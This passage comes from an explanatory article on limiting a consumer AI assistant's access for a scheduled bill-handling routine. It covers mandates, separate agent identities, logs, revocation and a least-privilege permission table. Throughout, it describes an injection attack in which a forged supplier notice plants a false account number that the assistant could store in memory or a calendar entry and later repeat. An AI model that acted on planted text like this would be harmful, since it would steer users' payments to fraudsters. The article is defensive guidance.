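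A signed mandate can therefore stop a shop or a hijacked agent from raising the price after the user agrees, but it doesn't show whether the user agreed to the right thing. If a fake invoice persuades the user to pay the wrong account, the signed mandate will list that account.

### Separate identities, logs and revocation

A consumer assistant usually acts through the user's own accounts. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes a workplace alternative in which Claude joins a team's Slack channels with its own accounts. An administrator can give Claude read-only access to a database in one channel and write access in another. The software blocks traffic to any host the administrator hasn't allowed, and revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere it used that identity.

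This arrangement keeps Claude out of employees' personal files, but it can also give people access they didn't have before. If a channel's settings let Claude read a code repository, any member can ask about the code, even someone who can't open the repository. The administrator has to choose permissions that suit the least trusted person in the channel.

Direct messages with Claude Tag still use the individual's own accounts. A consumer can give an assistant something like a separate identity by opening a second mail account, forwarding only the electricity company's messages to it, and connecting the assistant to that account alone. The connector may still request broad permissions, but the account contains little to steal. The forwarding rule runs outside the assistant, so a manipulated model can't change it. However, the consumer has to maintain another account, and the rule will occasionally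 miss a bill.

Logs are most useful when ordinary software writes them, rather than the assistant. OpenAI's workplace agents produce unalterable records of tool calls, schedule changes and anything the agent reads from or writes to memory. Consumers get less detail. Chrome shows the agent's steps in a work log, and Spark lists the files it has read or updated. Users who check the agent's work this way still have to know which files or websites shouldn't be there.

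Ending an assistant's access doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI advises companies to plan how they will revoke access and reverse actions before they let agents change outside systems. A consumer who suspects that the bills routine has gone wrong should first pause the schedule so it doesn't run again, then disconnect the mailbox and delete any saved browser logins. After that, they can check the calendar, drafts and memory for anything the assistant left behind. Google warns that turning Spark off doesn't delete files it has created or changed.

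### Permissions for the morning-bills routine

The plan below applies least privilege to the bills routine. It assumes the user has set up a second account for bills and shares that account's calendar with their main one. The 90-day period is a suggestion.

| Feature | Access granted | Needs approval | Forbidden | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | read forwarded bills; save drafts | sending a draft, which the user does by hand | sending, forwarding or deleting mail; creating inbox rules | after 90 days |
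| Calendar | add the company, amount and due date to the bills calendar | changing or deleting an event | inviting guests; adding links or account numbers; using other calendars | after 90 days |
| Browser | open the electricity company's site in a remote browser | each visit; the user logs in | payments, changes to account details and other sites | after each visit, when the user deletes the saved login |
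| Memory | none; the user's list of suppliers is in the task's instructions | any change to that list | saving anything from mail or web pages | the user reviews the list every 90 days |
| Schedule | one run a day, on mail received since the last run | changes to the instructions, time or connectors | creating other tasks; running whenever an email arrives | after 90 days |

Current products can enforce only part of this. In Claude, a user can block the sending tool and allow new calendar entries in every scheduled run. Turning memory off enforces the limit on memory, but it also affects other conversations. The companies' instructions describe no simple way to set an expiry date for a connector or schedule, so the user needs a reminder to renew or cancel it. Anthropic plans to let Claude Tag users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. This would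 also be useful in a consumer assistant.

The ban on account numbers in the calendar matters because a calendar entry can act as memory. If the assistant copies a false number into an event's description, it may read the number weeks later, even with memory turned off. A connector that let users restrict an event to a company, an amount and a date would prevent this. Without such a connector, the user can only put the rule in the instructions, which the model may not follow.

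The plan blocks the attack at several points. A stranger's notice can still reach the main mailbox, but the forwarding rule keeps it out of the assistant's account unless the stranger convincingly forges the electricity company's address or takes over the company's mail system. If the notice gets through, the assistant can read it but has no memory in which to save the number, so it can't retrieve the number three weeks later. The flatmate's question also goes to the main mailbox, where the routine can't see it or draft a reply.

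The protection covers only this routine. If the user has also connected the main mailbox for other conversations and asks in one of them for help answering the flatmate, the assistant may search the mail and find the stranger's notice. These permissions also don't affect the final payment, which the flatmate makes from their own bank account, so the user still needs to compare the account number with an earlier genuine bill before sending it.
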